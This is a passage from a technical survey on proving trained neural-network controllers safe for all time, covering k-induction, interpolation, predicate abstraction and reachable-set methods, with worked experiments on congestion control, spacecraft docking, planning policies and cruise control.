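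Akinwande and colleagues analyse a camera-based emergency braking system that Cai, Fan and Bak published in 2025. The car approaches a stationary obstacle and loses some speed to drag at every step, even if the network never brakes. This limits both the number of steps before it stops and the distance it can travel. Cai, Fan and Bak had divided the distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 undecided. Akinwande and colleagues proved 1,116 of these safe for the whole run. The drag argument alone proved 1,105 of them, using only the fact that the network's output cannot be negative. Analysing the network added the other 11.

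Proving a loop safe for all time requires an enclosure that returns inside earlier ones. If the tool computes each enclosure from the one before, and the enclosure after n steps lies inside the union of the earlier ones, then that union is an inductive invariant. It proves the loop safe for all time if it contains no bad state. Some methods continue the propagation until an enclosure lies inside this union.

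The argument can fail if the tool computes each set directly from the starting states. Such a set contains every state a run can reach at that step, but it may also contain others, whose successors the tool never followed. One of these sets must then fall inside the starting set, so that the safe stretch repeats. For the damped rotation, this happens after 12 steps, when the directly computed box is 0.995 times as wide as the starting square. The boxes in between are all safe, so 12 steps prove safety for all time. Computing each box from the previous one would never give this proof, because those boxes only grow.

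As posed, none of the 12 competition benchmarks meets any of these conditions. No benchmark description says that runs end at the horizon or gives a bound on path length that the horizon exceeds, and the published results mention no enclosure that returns inside earlier ones. The aircraft benchmark comes close, because its encounter has a 25-second countdown, but the check covers only the first 10 seconds. In the cruise-control benchmark, the lead car brakes steadily and would stop after about 16 seconds, but it is still moving at about 23 m/s at the five-second horizon. In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft that starts 99 metres from its target and obeys the speed limit can cover at most 16 metres within the 40-second horizon. The five tasks of Wu and colleagues have finite episodes of 500 steps, but their longest proof covers only 80 steps.

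## Experiments: k-induction on trained controllers

k-induction could extend bounded results like these to all time. Two published studies, which have two authors in common, have tried it on trained networks. Their largest queries contain 5 and 12 copies of the network. Most of what they prove is that the controller makes progress, and very little of it is about staying out of bad states.

### whiRL 2.0 and the Aurora congestion controller

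In the earlier study, Amir and colleagues present whiRL 2.0. Its predecessor used only bounded model checking, so it could find violations but could rarely show that there were none. At each k, whiRL 2.0 first looks for a violation by bounded model checking and then tries a k-induction proof, raising k until it has an answer or runs out of time. Marabou, an SMT-based neural-network verifier, solves the queries for both steps.

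The main test used Aurora, the sending-rate controller. Its input consists of three measurements for each of its last ten decisions: how fast the packet delay is changing, how the delay compares with the lowest seen so far, and how the sending rate compares with the rate at which packets arrive. A positive output raises the rate and a negative one lowers it.

The state is this list of 30 numbers. At each decision the oldest three drop out and the other 27 carry over. Amir and colleagues treat every state as an initial state, because a congestion controller should recover from any starting point.

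They wanted to prove two liveness properties. If network conditions stay excellent, Aurora should eventually raise its rate, and if they stay poor, it should eventually lower it. Call a state good if the network does what is wanted there, and write this G(x). The query is then

T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬G(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ)

If no values satisfy this formula, every k consecutive states include a good one, so good states keep recurring however long the run is. There is no separate base case, since the run may start anywhere.

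The proof succeeded at k = 2 within seconds for excellent conditions, but for poor conditions it needed k = 5 and took about 4.5 hours on a six-core desktop computer.

Both results are stronger than a claim that something eventually happens. whiRL 2.0 proved, for runs of any length, that under excellent conditions Aurora never makes two decisions in a row without raising its rate. This is a safety property because any violation would show up after two decisions. The proof also implies that Aurora raises its rate when its input is ten identical observations of excellent conditions. An eleventh identical observation would leave that input unchanged, so if Aurora failed to raise its rate once, it could fail forever, and no k would give a proof.

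In other respects the results are weaker than they sound. If, under excellent conditions, Aurora alternately raised its sending rate by 1% and cut it by 10%, it would satisfy the property forever, but after twenty decisions the rate would be down to 39% of its starting value. Amir and colleagues' appendix also defines poor conditions narrowly, as a sending rate at least twice the arrival rate while delay stays low. This happens when a network has little buffer space and drops packets immediately. The proof does not cover congestion that shows up as growing delay.

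### A video streamer and a job scheduler

Pensieve chooses the resolution for each four-second chunk of a video. Its network takes 25 numbers as input, including the download times of the last eight chunks. If downloads have been slow and little video is left in the buffer, Pensieve should lower the resolution. whiRL 2.0 proved a version of this property at k = 1 in about 20 minutes. Every run ends when the video has downloaded, so the proof does not have to cover infinite runs.

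The formal property covers far fewer cases than the description. All eight download times must be equal, and their shared value can be any of 111 values from 4 to 15 seconds, in steps of 0.1. The buffer is fixed at four seconds and the last chunk at the second-lowest of six resolutions, so only the number of remaining chunks varies freely. The proof therefore doesn't cover a steady download time of 7.05 seconds, or any history that mixes 7 seconds with 8. The conclusion is also weak, because it only requires some lower resolution to get a higher probability than the highest one. Pensieve could satisfy it while moving up from the second-lowest resolution to a middle one.

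This property concerns a single network call. It holds at every step because it holds for every input of the specified kind, so induction adds nothing. Induction also adds nothing to any safety property of single states when every state is initial. Any bad state is then a violation at step zero, so the system is safe only if it has no bad states, and raising k cannot help.

For DeepRM, which assigns processors and memory to waiting jobs, Amir and colleagues checked a single network call instead of using k-induction, and let the measured resource use take any value. Within seconds, Marabou proved that whenever the queue holds five identical jobs, the network ranks scheduling job 2 above waiting, even when no resources are free and waiting is the only sensible choice. The older tool had found counterexamples one by one, and this proof showed that they were instances of a general rule.

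### The "invariants" found by binary search

whiRL 2.0 can also search for what Amir and colleagues call invariants. Aurora sometimes lowers its rate under excellent conditions, so they looked for a limit on how much. Marabou is asked whether any excellent history gives an output at or below some negative number b. If the answer is yes, the search moves b further down, and if it is no, it moves b up. Each query halves the remaining range, so a range 100 units wide takes 14 queries to narrow to 0.01. The result is a value that the output never reaches.

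Another search fixes the output and varies the inputs. It looks for a threshold such that Aurora always lowers its rate when all ten past sending ratios lie between that threshold and a maximum set by the user. Amir and colleagues ran it on several copies of Aurora that they had trained to the same average reward, and found that the copies had learned different rules. Some responded to the proportion between the highest and lowest recent ratios, and others to the absolute values. Testing on the training reward would not have revealed this difference.

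Neither search is for an inductive invariant of the kind needed to prove safety. Amir and colleagues define an invariant as a division of the states into two sets with no transition from one to the other, but the queries contain one copy of the network and no transition, so they establish only a bound on one network call.

Such a bound holds for all time because it holds in every state. But it excludes no states, so it is of little use as an auxiliary invariant, though it might save the solver some work. The set of excellent histories is smaller, but it is not inductive, because a single slow packet can end a run of excellent conditions whatever Aurora does.

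### A spacecraft approaching its target

In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024) applied k-induction to a version of the docking task that the competition tools could not solve. A small spacecraft has to approach another one at the origin. The state is two position coordinates and two velocities, and the network outputs a thrust in each direction. The equations of motion are linear for a fixed time step.

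Distance to the target is the obvious measure of progress, but it need not fall at every step, because a spacecraft that is drifting away cannot turn round at once. Mandal and colleagues therefore allowed an alternative. Let d be the distance |x| + |y| and v the corresponding sum for the velocities. After k steps, one of the two must have fallen by more than a small amount ε:

dₖ < d₀ − ε  or  vₖ < v₀ − ε

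If this holds from every state, the spacecraft must move closer at some point. Otherwise its speed would fall by more than ε again and again until it became negative, which is impossible.

Adding the two coordinates instead of using the straight-line distance keeps the formula piecewise linear, as Marabou requires. Mandal and colleagues first tried polar coordinates, in which the straight-line distance is itself a coordinate. This simplified the property but made the equations of motion so non-linear that the team dropped the approach.

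The term "k-induction" applies only loosely here. The query has k copies of the network and starts from an arbitrary state, but it does not assume k consecutive safe states. Success at k also does not guarantee success at k + 1, because a spacecraft can be closer after three steps and further away after four.

The proof covers positions within 25 metres of the target and velocities of up to 0.2 m/s, both measured along each axis. Mandal and colleagues cut this box into 25 subregions and split any that timed out, ending with 71. All 71 passed, with k ranging from 1 to 12 and a median of 3. Half took less than two seconds, and the slowest took 4,296 seconds. The average was 194 seconds, for a total of almost four hours. Subregions near the target were the hardest.

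These results are for a retrained controller. The original network had two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and its queries ran for a long time. In many subregions, Marabou found counterexamples at every k that Mandal and colleagues tried. In one counterexample, the spacecraft starts almost at rest, about 0.7 metres from the target, and moves steadily away for many steps before it turns round. The property was false, so a faster solver would not have helped.

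Mandal and colleagues then changed the controller in several ways:

- They reduced each hidden layer to 20 neurons and replaced tanh with ReLU.
- They removed the current speed and the speed limit from the network's inputs.
- They started training runs within 5 metres of the target, where the original task had used up to 150.
- They rewarded progress in the same distance |x| + |y| that the property uses.

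The new reward for a step is the increase in 2·2^(−d/5) + 2·2^(−d/0.5). Moving from 1 metre away to 0.5 metres earns 0.62, while moving from 10 metres to 9.5 earns only 0.04. The retrained controller flies almost straight to the target from the starting point of the earlier counterexample.

### What the docking proof leaves open

The argument that the spacecraft must move closer depends on the property holding in every state of the run. Marabou checked it only for runs that start in the box, and Mandal and colleagues report no check that the spacecraft is still in the box k steps later. A spacecraft at the edge that drifts outward at 0.2 m/s leaves at the next step unless its thrusters can reverse its motion within that step. It can also leave the box by speeding up, even within the task's speed limit, which rises with distance and is about 0.25 m/s at 25 metres. A proof for all time would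 need a set of states inside the box to which every run returns after each group of k steps.

Such a set may be hard to find. In a separate attempt, Mandal and colleagues divided a box with positions up to 10 metres and velocities up to 1.6 m/s into cells, and worked out which cells could lead to which. Every cell had a path out of the box. Some of those paths existed only because the cells were coarse, but using smaller cells did not remove the problem.

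The property also cannot hold everywhere in the box. When the spacecraft is at rest at the target, its distance and speed are both zero, so neither can decrease. The 71 subregions must therefore leave out a small area around the target, presumably the docking zone.

Even if the spacecraft stayed in the box, it might never arrive. Mandal and colleagues point this out and name a further property that they left unproved: whenever a step brings the spacecraft closer, it must be closer by more than ε within some number of steps. As written, this would not be enough. Consider a run in which the distance alternates between 10 and 9 metres and the speed between 0.1 and 0.2 m/s:

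| Step | Distance | Speed | What fell since the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.1 | – |
| 1 | 9 | 0.2 | distance |
| 2 | 10 | 0.1 | speed |
| 3 | 9 | 0.2 | distance |

For ε below 0.1, this run satisfies both properties forever and never reaches the target. The actual controller may well not behave this way, but ruling that out requires a measure that keeps decreasing over the whole approach. The k-induction result also doesn't cover the speed limit, for which Mandal and colleagues relied on a certificate instead.

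### Why these queries were manageable

| Controller | What the solver proved | k | Hidden neurons in the query | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | a rise in any two decisions, excellent conditions | 2 | 96 | seconds |
| Aurora | a cut in any five decisions, poor conditions | 5 | 240 | 4.5 hours |
| Pensieve | highest resolution not preferred, 111 download times | 1 | – | 20 minutes |
| Docking | distance or speed lower after k steps | 1–12 | 40–480 | up to 72 minutes per subregion |

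The networks were small, with 48 hidden neurons for Aurora and 40 for the retrained docking controller. With the original docking network, a single query at k = 12 would have contained 6,144 neurons.

Aurora's environment is also unusually easy to specify. Each new state copies 27 numbers from the previous one and adds three new measurements, and this sliding window is the only link between copies of the neural network that Amir and colleagues describe. The new measurements can take any value in the allowed range, whatever Aurora has just done. A proof therefore covers every real computer network whose measurements stay in that range, without modeling queues or competing traffic. But it can't establish anything that depends on how the internet responds to Aurora, such as whether lowering the rate relieves congestion.

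Allowing every state as an initial state helped most, because it removed the need for an inductive strengthening. This is rarely possible for safety properties, because most systems have doomed states like those of the two cars. The property then holds only from some states, and the proof has to describe them. Neither study had to solve that problem. Where k was greater than 1, the property was about progress and was meant to hold from every state considered.

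### k-induction in 2025 and 2026

No k-induction run on a trained network in a closed loop seems to have appeared since. The comparison table in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) includes no k-induction tool. Only three of its entries cover more than one step, and two of those give probabilistic guarantees. Recent papers that use the k-induction idea, such as *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) and *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026), apply it to barrier certificates.

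k-induction is in regular use on ordinary control programs. ESBMC, a software model checker, can run it on the code of industrial controllers, which read their sensors, compute and set their outputs in an endless loop. According to *ESBMC-PLC* (2026), k-induction is the only one of the tool's engines that can prove that a property of such a loop always holds. In one of the paper's examples, a stairwell light, the base case found a violation at k = 2 in which a timer keeps the light on after the motion sensor has stopped detecting motion.

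*ESBMC-Arduino* (2026) reports that for these programs, the tool proves properties at small k when they do not depend on stored state, but may answer "unknown" when values carry over from one pass to the next. The usual remedy is an auxiliary invariant. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the tool, describes a newer way to find one, in which a language model proposes loop invariants and ESBMC uses only those it can prove. A wrong suggestion wastes time but cannot make the proof unsound. This method is not specific to hand-written code, so it might also work for a loop that contains a network, if the solver can handle the network.

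At present, software verifiers mostly cannot prove a neural-network controller safe for all time. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tests eight of them on 912 pieces of neural-network code written in C. These tools reason about the exact rounding of every operation, which makes the task harder than for a verifier that works with real numbers. All the properties concern one evaluation of the code, with no environment or control loop. The benchmark includes 296 tasks from networks trained for cart-pole balancing, formation flying and a lunar lander, with two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons. With 15 minutes per task, CBMC solved 80 of these 296 tasks and the other seven tools solved none.

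ESBMC had the most correct answers among the tools that made no mistakes, but it could prove safety only for very small networks. In one family with layers of 4 to 24 neurons, all its safety proofs were for layers of 4. K-induction needs at least one copy of the network in every query, so ESBMC cannot yet handle a closed loop with a cart-pole network. On the same benchmark, ESBMC's correct answers rose from 162 with its 2024 version to 231 with its 2025 version, then fell to 114 with its 2026 version. The 2025 version also gave ten wrong answers. The leading tools had already failed on most properties in an earlier version of the benchmark, described in *NeuroCodeBench* (2023).

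The same experiments exposed a fault in the k-induction implementation of one tool, ESBMC. When Manino and colleagues ran older versions of ESBMC, the number of unsafe programs reported as safe jumped from 34 with the 2021 version to 234 with the 2022 version, and was still 210 a year later. They traced the jump to an error in the k-induction code that nobody had noticed until the first version of the benchmark came out. Years earlier, Beyer and colleagues had described a different unsound step case in the same tool. Certificates like those that Yu and colleagues construct for circuits could expose such errors.

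### Small networks, or networks trained for proof

A fair criticism is that k-induction has worked only on networks with a few dozen neurons. Marzari and colleagues call scalability the main bottleneck for proofs about many steps. They add that the field has no standard benchmarks for such proofs, so it is hard to tell whether a method that succeeds on one controller will work on another.

Amir and colleagues chose computer networking partly because good controllers there are small and their inputs have a clear meaning. Aurora, for example, matched the best congestion controllers of its time with 48 hidden neurons. Mandal and colleagues argue that designers should train controllers with the proof in mind. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) makes a similar argument for controllers that must reach a goal while avoiding obstacles, and notes that much of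 the recent work had analysed networks whose parameters were already fixed. Wu and colleagues also achieved their longer horizons by training for verification.

The docking study partly supports this reply. Retraining turned a false property into one that Marabou could prove, and the proof held well beyond the 5 metres used in training. However, Mandal and colleagues changed the network's size, its inputs, the reward and the task together, so it is unclear which change was responsible. They also made the task easier and had not yet scaled it back up to the original starting distances. A controller that works from camera images could not shrink to 40 neurons in the same way. For controllers with a few meaningful inputs, training for proof looks more promising than waiting for faster solvers, though it has not yet produced a k-induction proof that such a controller avoids bad states it could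 otherwise reach.

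## Experiments: interpolation and abstraction on neural networks

Published experiments on trained controllers are even rarer for interpolation than for k-induction. There seems to be no published run of McMillan's algorithm on a closed loop with a trained network. There also seems to be none for solvers of constrained Horn clauses, which take the conditions on an inductive invariant as logical implications and search for a set that satisfies them. This is hard to confirm because such a run could be a baseline in a paper about another method, as some IC3 runs on neural policies were. None of those IC3 runs finished.

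Researchers have extracted interpolants from single networks, though, and have proved small neural policies safe for all time with a related technique called predicate abstraction. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2017) made early use of interpolants on networks whose activations take only two values. It splits a network into two blocks and uses interpolants over the activations passed between them to speed up the search for a small input change that alters the classification.

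### From one input to a region

Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, used interpolants to explain why a network assigns an input to a particular class. They computed the interpolants with OpenSMT, an SMT solver. Formula A sets the input equal to a given sample. Formula B contains the network, the allowed range of each input and the condition that the network outputs a class other than the sample's. The two formulas contradict each other and share only the input variables, so an interpolant describes a set of inputs that includes the sample, and every allowed input in the set gets the sample's class.

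A toy network from Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, is small enough to do by hand. It has three inputs between 0 and 4 and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₃)  and  h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁ − x₃)

The network outputs class 1 if h₁ ≥ 4h₂ and class 2 otherwise. The sample (1, 1, 3) gives h₁ = 5 and h₂ = 0, so the network outputs class 1.

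To refute class 2, a solver can split on the second neuron. If the neuron is off, class 2 needs h₁ < 0, which is impossible for any input, so the interpolant is "true". If the neuron is on, then x₂ − x₁ − x₃ ≥ 0, but this expression is −3 at the sample. A's share of the Farkas sum gives x₁ + x₃ − x₂ ≥ 3, and negating B's share gives x₁ + x₃ − x₂ > 0. Both are valid interpolants, so the proof about one input also classifies every other input in a half-space. Neither half-space covers all of class 1, which is the set where 6x₁ + 5x₃ ≥ 4x₂.

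### The size and shape of the interpolants

Labbaf and colleagues compared five ways of extracting an interpolant, ordered from the logically strongest to the weakest. The table gives averages per sample.

| Task | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Seconds | Inequalities: strongest | Middle three | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-attack risk | 13 | 50 | 0.03–0.04 | 20 | 51 | 198 |
| Obesity level | 15 | 10, 20, 10 | 0.3–0.4 | 29 | 46 | 64 |
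| Handwritten digits | 784 | 200 | 9–11 | 927 | 209 | 67,331 |

The strongest method was useless here because it always returned the sample itself. The middle three gave larger regions. The number of inequalities defining these regions matches one per hidden neuron plus one per rival class (50 + 1, 40 + 6 and 200 + 9). This suggests that the solver fixed every neuron in the on or off state it has at the sample. If so, each region lies inside a single on/off pattern of the network.

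For the heart-attack network, removing every redundant inequality left about 4 to 6 of the 51, but took 8 to 17 seconds per sample instead of 0.04. On the two larger networks, the same step exceeded the two-hour limit for the whole set of samples.

Depth was a bigger obstacle than the number of inputs. On digit-recognition networks with one to four hidden layers of 50 neurons, the running time rose steeply with each layer. Kolárik and colleagues later found that this direct method never finished within their time limits of 5 to 15 minutes per sample on networks with more than four layers.

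They got much further by using the sample to simplify the search. One option, guiding, makes the solver try each neuron's phase at the sample first, which cannot affect correctness. Another option, fixing, keeps only that phase in the formula and adds its condition to the final region. The experiments covered image networks with up to 14 hidden layers of 50 neurons. Fixing every neuron worked well on traffic signs but timed out on some of the deeper networks for the other two image sets. Leaving a few important neurons free usually solved this. The formulas could reach hundreds of megabytes.

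On heart-attack networks with one to four layers, the regions from fixing always contained those from guiding alone, although one might expect fixing to shrink them. The toy network suggests why. The interpolant from A's share requires x₁ + x₃ − x₂ ≥ 3, but the neuron stays off whenever this expression is positive, and fixing adds essentially that weaker condition.

### What changes in a loop

These experiments show that a solver can extract interpolants from trained networks with hundreds of neurons. They are a favourable case because A contains a single point, so the solver can compute every neuron directly from the known inputs. McMillan's algorithm instead starts from a set of states. When Labbaf and colleagues started from a region, given by an interval for each input, the average time for the heart-attack network rose from 0.04 to 2.53 seconds.

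The interpolant's shape would also change. In the explanations, the whole network belongs to B, and the common extraction methods give a convex region. In McMillan's algorithm, the first copy of the network belongs to A, so the interpolant can be a union of many pieces. Nobody seems to have measured how these interpolants grow from round to round on a trained controller, or tested whether the algorithm terminates.

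Fixing neurons does not carry over easily from explanations to invariants, because an invariant must contain every reachable state, while an explanation can use any region around the sample. If every neuron keeps one phase throughout the invariant, the network is a linear function there. Guiding could still help, for example by trying the phases from a simulated run first.

Kolárik and colleagues also searched for inductive invariants, but over the layers of one network instead of over time. A state is the list of activations in one layer, and a step computes the next layer. Their tool generates candidate inequalities from templates and keeps those that pass the inductive checks, without using interpolation. On medical networks with at most eight layers, it mostly timed out unless the neurons were fixed, and it timed out on every image network.

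### Predicate abstraction of neural policies

Safety proofs with no step limit exist for neural policies in planning problems, where every state variable is a bounded integer and the network chooses among a few actions. In *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022) group states by predicates, which are linear conditions such as x ≥ 3. All states that satisfy the same predicates form one abstract state. One abstract state can step to another if the network's chosen action can lead from at least one state in the first to a state in the second.

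The search starts from the groups that contain initial states and follows the steps between groups. If it never reaches a group with a bad state, the policy is safe, and the union of the groups it reached is an inductive strengthening. The doubling loop is an example, although its state is a real number. The predicates x ≤ 0 and x ≤ 1 create three groups, and the group with x ≤ 0 can step only to itself, so the proof is complete.

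Each solver query concerns one step and needs only one copy of the network. Vinzent and colleagues first run a fast check that ignores the network, then use Marabou to check whether the step is possible if the integer variables can take fractional values. If Marabou finds a solution with x = 2.5, for example, the algorithm tries x ≤ 2 and x ≥ 3 separately. Without Marabou, when the general solver Z3 handled the network queries alone, the construction finished in only a few settings.

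The number of predicates matters a great deal. Using few makes each group large and the network queries hard, but using many creates too many groups. An intermediate number gave the best results. In 2022, people still had to supply the predicates.

### Finding the predicates automatically

Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, automated this choice. Their tool starts with no predicates and looks for a path of groups that leads to a bad state. It then tests whether the path is real:

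1. It asks whether the actions on the path can be carried out in order, ignoring the network. If they can't, it adds predicates that track the failed condition backwards along the path.
2. If they can, it takes one concrete run and evaluates the network at each state. If the network chooses every action on the path, the violation is real.
3. If the network chooses a different action at some state s, the tool takes another state in the same group where the network does choose the required action. It adds predicates that separate the two states and tracks them backwards too.

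The tool then searches again. Each query contains at most one copy of the network. The process must end because there are finitely many states and each refinement splits at least one group. Over the real numbers it may never end, and on the doubling loop it produces the same endless halving as k-induction.

Software verifiers often get their predicates from interpolants instead, and Rümmer lists computing abstractions among the main uses of interpolation. This approach could be easier to apply to neural controllers than McMillan's full algorithm, because an unhelpful interpolant would only add a useless predicate.

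### Which policies were safe

The 2023 experiments used 27 trained policies, each with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. In Blocksworld, a state is bad if too many blocks are on the table. In the 8-puzzle, certain tile positions are bad, and in Transport, an overloaded truck must not cross a bridge. The time limit was 12 hours.

| Problem | Policies | Proved safe | Unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
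| Blocksworld, 4 blocks | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocksworld, 6 blocks | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Blocksworld, 8 blocks | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 8-puzzle | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Transport | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

With the better of the two refinement methods, the proofs took between 9 seconds and 11 hours 45 minutes. The final lists had 19 to 128 predicates. For comparison, bounded model checking in the 2022 study covered at most 7 steps on these kinds of problems within 12 hours, and at most 4 with the largest networks.

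Vinzent and colleagues also translated the policies into the input language of nuXmv, a general model checker, and ran six of its methods. None proved any policy safe, and IC3 did not finish on any policy, safe or unsafe. Another method combined k-induction with predicate abstraction, which makes this a third trial of k-induction on trained networks, besides those on whiRL 2.0's controllers and the docking spacecraft. nuXmv did find all six violations, three of them faster than the new tool. The six methods did not include McMillan's algorithm.

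The comparison is evidence against giving a network to a general model checker as ordinary constraints. It is weaker evidence about IC3 itself, because nobody paired IC3 with a solver built for networks, whereas Vinzent and colleagues used one for predicate abstraction.

A policy that gets stuck early could count as safe in these results, because a run stops when the policy chooses an action that is impossible in the current state. According to the 2022 paper, the trained policies mostly chose possible actions, but checking for such dead ends would need considerably harder queries.

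Later work has not removed the scaling problem. In *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, Vinzent, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to identify the variables that affect the network's choice and add predicates only for those. This sometimes helped, but no version was consistently best. In *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026) extended the method to bound the probability of reaching a bad state. General model checkers again did poorly.

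### Fast verifiers and interpolating solvers

Fast network verifiers rely on bounds and splitting, as CLIPPER does, but Kolárik and colleagues note that they typically lack interpolation. An experiment by Labbaf and colleagues gives some idea of how much better these verifiers handle deeper networks than OpenSMT, which does produce interpolants. From one to four layers, the running time of VeriX, an explanation tool built on a network verifier, grew only moderately, while OpenSMT's grew much faster. They attribute this to OpenSMT having no optimisations for networks.

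Network verifiers are also designed for a simpler kind of question. Marzari and colleagues describe checks of a single decision as the most mature kind of verification for learned policies. A control loop also includes the environment, which may be nondeterministic, as Zhou and Tripakis point out. For linear motion, extra ReLU layers can compute the next state and extra inputs can represent the environment's choices, but non-linear motion needs more than this.

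### Could a verifier's proof supply interpolants?

Some verifiers now produce proofs in a suitable form. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) uses Farkas-style proofs to back up an "unsatisfiable" answer. Such a proof is essentially a tree in which each branch fixes the phase of a neuron and each leaf gives coefficients that combine the remaining linear constraints into a contradiction.

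In principle, this is enough to build an interpolant. A's share of the sum at each leaf gives an inequality, and the rules that Cimatti and colleagues describe combine these inequalities. The proof may also contain derived bounds, and any bound that depends on both A and B needs its own partial interpolant.

The interpolant's size depends mainly on the number of leaves in the verifier's tree of splits. If a verifier had to split fully on 20 neurons, the tree would have about a million leaves, and the interpolant could have as many inequalities. Good bounds can avoid all such splits, as CLIPPER's did on small starting sets. A proof with no splits would give about one inequality for each step at which a violation could occur, plus any bounds on the next state that the proof used.

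Those extra bounds may be a more serious problem than the size. A verifier that works forwards computes a box around the states after the first step and uses it to bound every later neuron. The refutation then holds only inside that box, so the interpolant must stay inside it. The algorithm would then behave much like reachable-set propagation and could lose the generality that makes interpolation attractive. A verifier could try to loosen the box as far as the refutation allows before extracting the interpolant, but this would take more queries.

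A large interpolant would also be awkward to use in the next round. Each Marabou query takes a conjunction of linear constraints on a network's inputs and outputs, so a starting set made of a thousand pieces would need a thousand queries.

Rounding errors are easier to deal with, because an exact solver can check the final invariant, however it was produced, using one copy of the network.

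## Comparison: proofs for all time from reachable sets and supplied invariants

Proofs for all time exist for neural controllers, but hardly any come from k-induction or interpolation. Some come from tools that compute reachable states until no new ones appear. For others, people wrote an invariant or a set of rules for the controller, and a solver checked the network against it.

### Following the reachable states until they close

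Bacci and colleagues compute sets of states forward step by step, as the competition tools do, but without a fixed horizon. From the initial set X₀ they compute X₁, X₂ and so on, where each set contains every state that one step can reach from the set before it. They stop when some Xₖ lies inside the union of X₀ to Xₖ₋₁. That union is then an inductive invariant, and it proves safety if it contains no bad state. If one of the sets contains a bad state, the result is inconclusive, because the sets are over-approximations and the system may never reach that state.

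Each set is a union of template polyhedra. A template is a fixed list of directions, and the tool computes how far the next set extends in each of them. For example, an optimiser finds the smallest possible gap between two cars at the next step, subject to the constraints for the network, the cars' motion and the current polyhedron. The tool solves one such problem for each combination of direction, action and polyhedron in the current set.

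The cruise controller shows how much depends on the template. The state is the position, speed and acceleration of both cars. The lead car starts between 40 and 50 metres along the road and drives at a constant speed, so its possible positions always span 10 metres.

A rectangular template bounds the two positions separately. Suppose the car behind always settles 10 metres back, the distance the training reward favoured in this example. When the lead car is between 100 and 110 metres along the road, the car behind is between 90 and 100. A single box around these states also contains the state where both cars are at 100 metres, which is a crash, even though the gap is 10 metres in every real run.

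An octagon bounds the gap, but it also bounds each car's position, and the lead car moves 2.8 metres per step. Each new octagon so reaches 2.8 metres further along the road than all the earlier ones and cannot lie inside their union. The computation therefore never ends, however well the network controls the car.

The template that worked has eight directions, which give upper and lower bounds on the gap, the difference in speed, the lead car's speed and the rear car's acceleration. It leaves out absolute position, so each polyhedron extends along the road without limit, and a state five kilometres down the road can lie in a set computed for the first few seconds. Bacci and colleagues built into the template the fact that the cars' positions matter only through the gap; the tool did not derive it.

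None of these directions combines the gap with the closing speed, so each polyhedron is a box in those two variables. No single box that includes a positive closing speed can be invariant, but a union of boxes can be, because a step that leaves one box may end in another. The final sets contained 610 polyhedra on average, enough to approximate the curve of braking distances with a staircase.

| System | Hidden neurons | Template | Proved safe | Average steps until closed | Average time |
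|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 2 × 32 | rectangle | 11 of 11 | 237 | 40 s |
| Bouncing ball | 2 × 32 | octagon | 11 of 11 | 203 | 47 s |
| Cruise control, exact sensors | 2 × 64 | custom | 20 of 22 | 467 | 171 s |
| Cruise control, sensor error up to 0.05 | 2 × 64 | custom | 5 of 22 | 226 | 124 s |
| Cart-pole, steps of 0.001 s | 2 × 64 | custom | 4 of 6 | 27 | 67 s |
| Cart-pole, steps of 0.02 s | 2 × 64 | custom | 3 of 6 | 100 | 174 s |

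The averages cover only the successful runs, and the time limit was 300 seconds. Bacci and colleagues write that only a few cruise controllers remained safe with sensor error, but the other 17 runs ended without a proof, and some of those controllers may well be safe.

For the cart-pole, a state is bad if the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees. The template is an octagon over the pole's angle and angular velocity, so it does not constrain the cart, which may roll any distance. But the network also takes the cart's position and velocity as inputs, and the on/off encoding needs a constant M larger than any value a neuron can take. Unless the network gives those two inputs no weight, a cart far enough away will push some neuron past M. The seven cart-pole proofs therefore seem to hold only while the cart stays within some finite range, although Bacci and colleagues state that M puts no bound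 on the states.

As a shortcut, Bacci and colleagues also computed from the network alone the ranges of inputs for which it can choose each action, then used those ranges as switching rules in the model. This shortcut failed on every controller because it either was too coarse or ran out of time.

For the two cars, k-induction needs at least 81 copies of the network in one formula. The reachable sets took 467 steps on average to close, but each optimisation problem contained at most one copy.

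### Checking a given invariant in two halves

If someone supplies the invariant, all that remains is to check it over one step. Even this was too hard for Z3 on all but small networks, and the network verifiers of the time could not accept the equations of motion. Zhou and Tripakis get around both problems by cutting the condition at the controller's output. The full condition for a candidate Inv is

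Inv(s) ∧ a = f(s) ∧ Env(s, a, s′) → Inv(s′)

where f is the network and Env describes how the environment responds to the action a. They replace it with two conditions, linked by a new formula called the bridge predicate:

Inv(s) ∧ a = f(s) → Bridge(s, a)

Bridge(s, a) ∧ Env(s, a, s′) → Inv(s′)

A network verifier can handle the first condition because it contains the network but no motion. Z3 suits the second, which contains the motion without the network. Together, the two conditions imply the full condition.

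The bridge has to specify which outputs go with which states. Zhou and Tripakis show this with a counter that must stay between 0 and 3. The controller outputs −1 at 0, 1 and 2, which adds one to the count, and outputs 1 at 3, which resets it to 0. A bridge that only requires the output to be −1 or 1 allows −1 at 3, which would take the count to 4. A bridge that requires −1 at 0, 1 and 2, and 1 at 3, rules that out, and both conditions hold.

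For real-valued states, an algorithm builds the bridge piece by piece:

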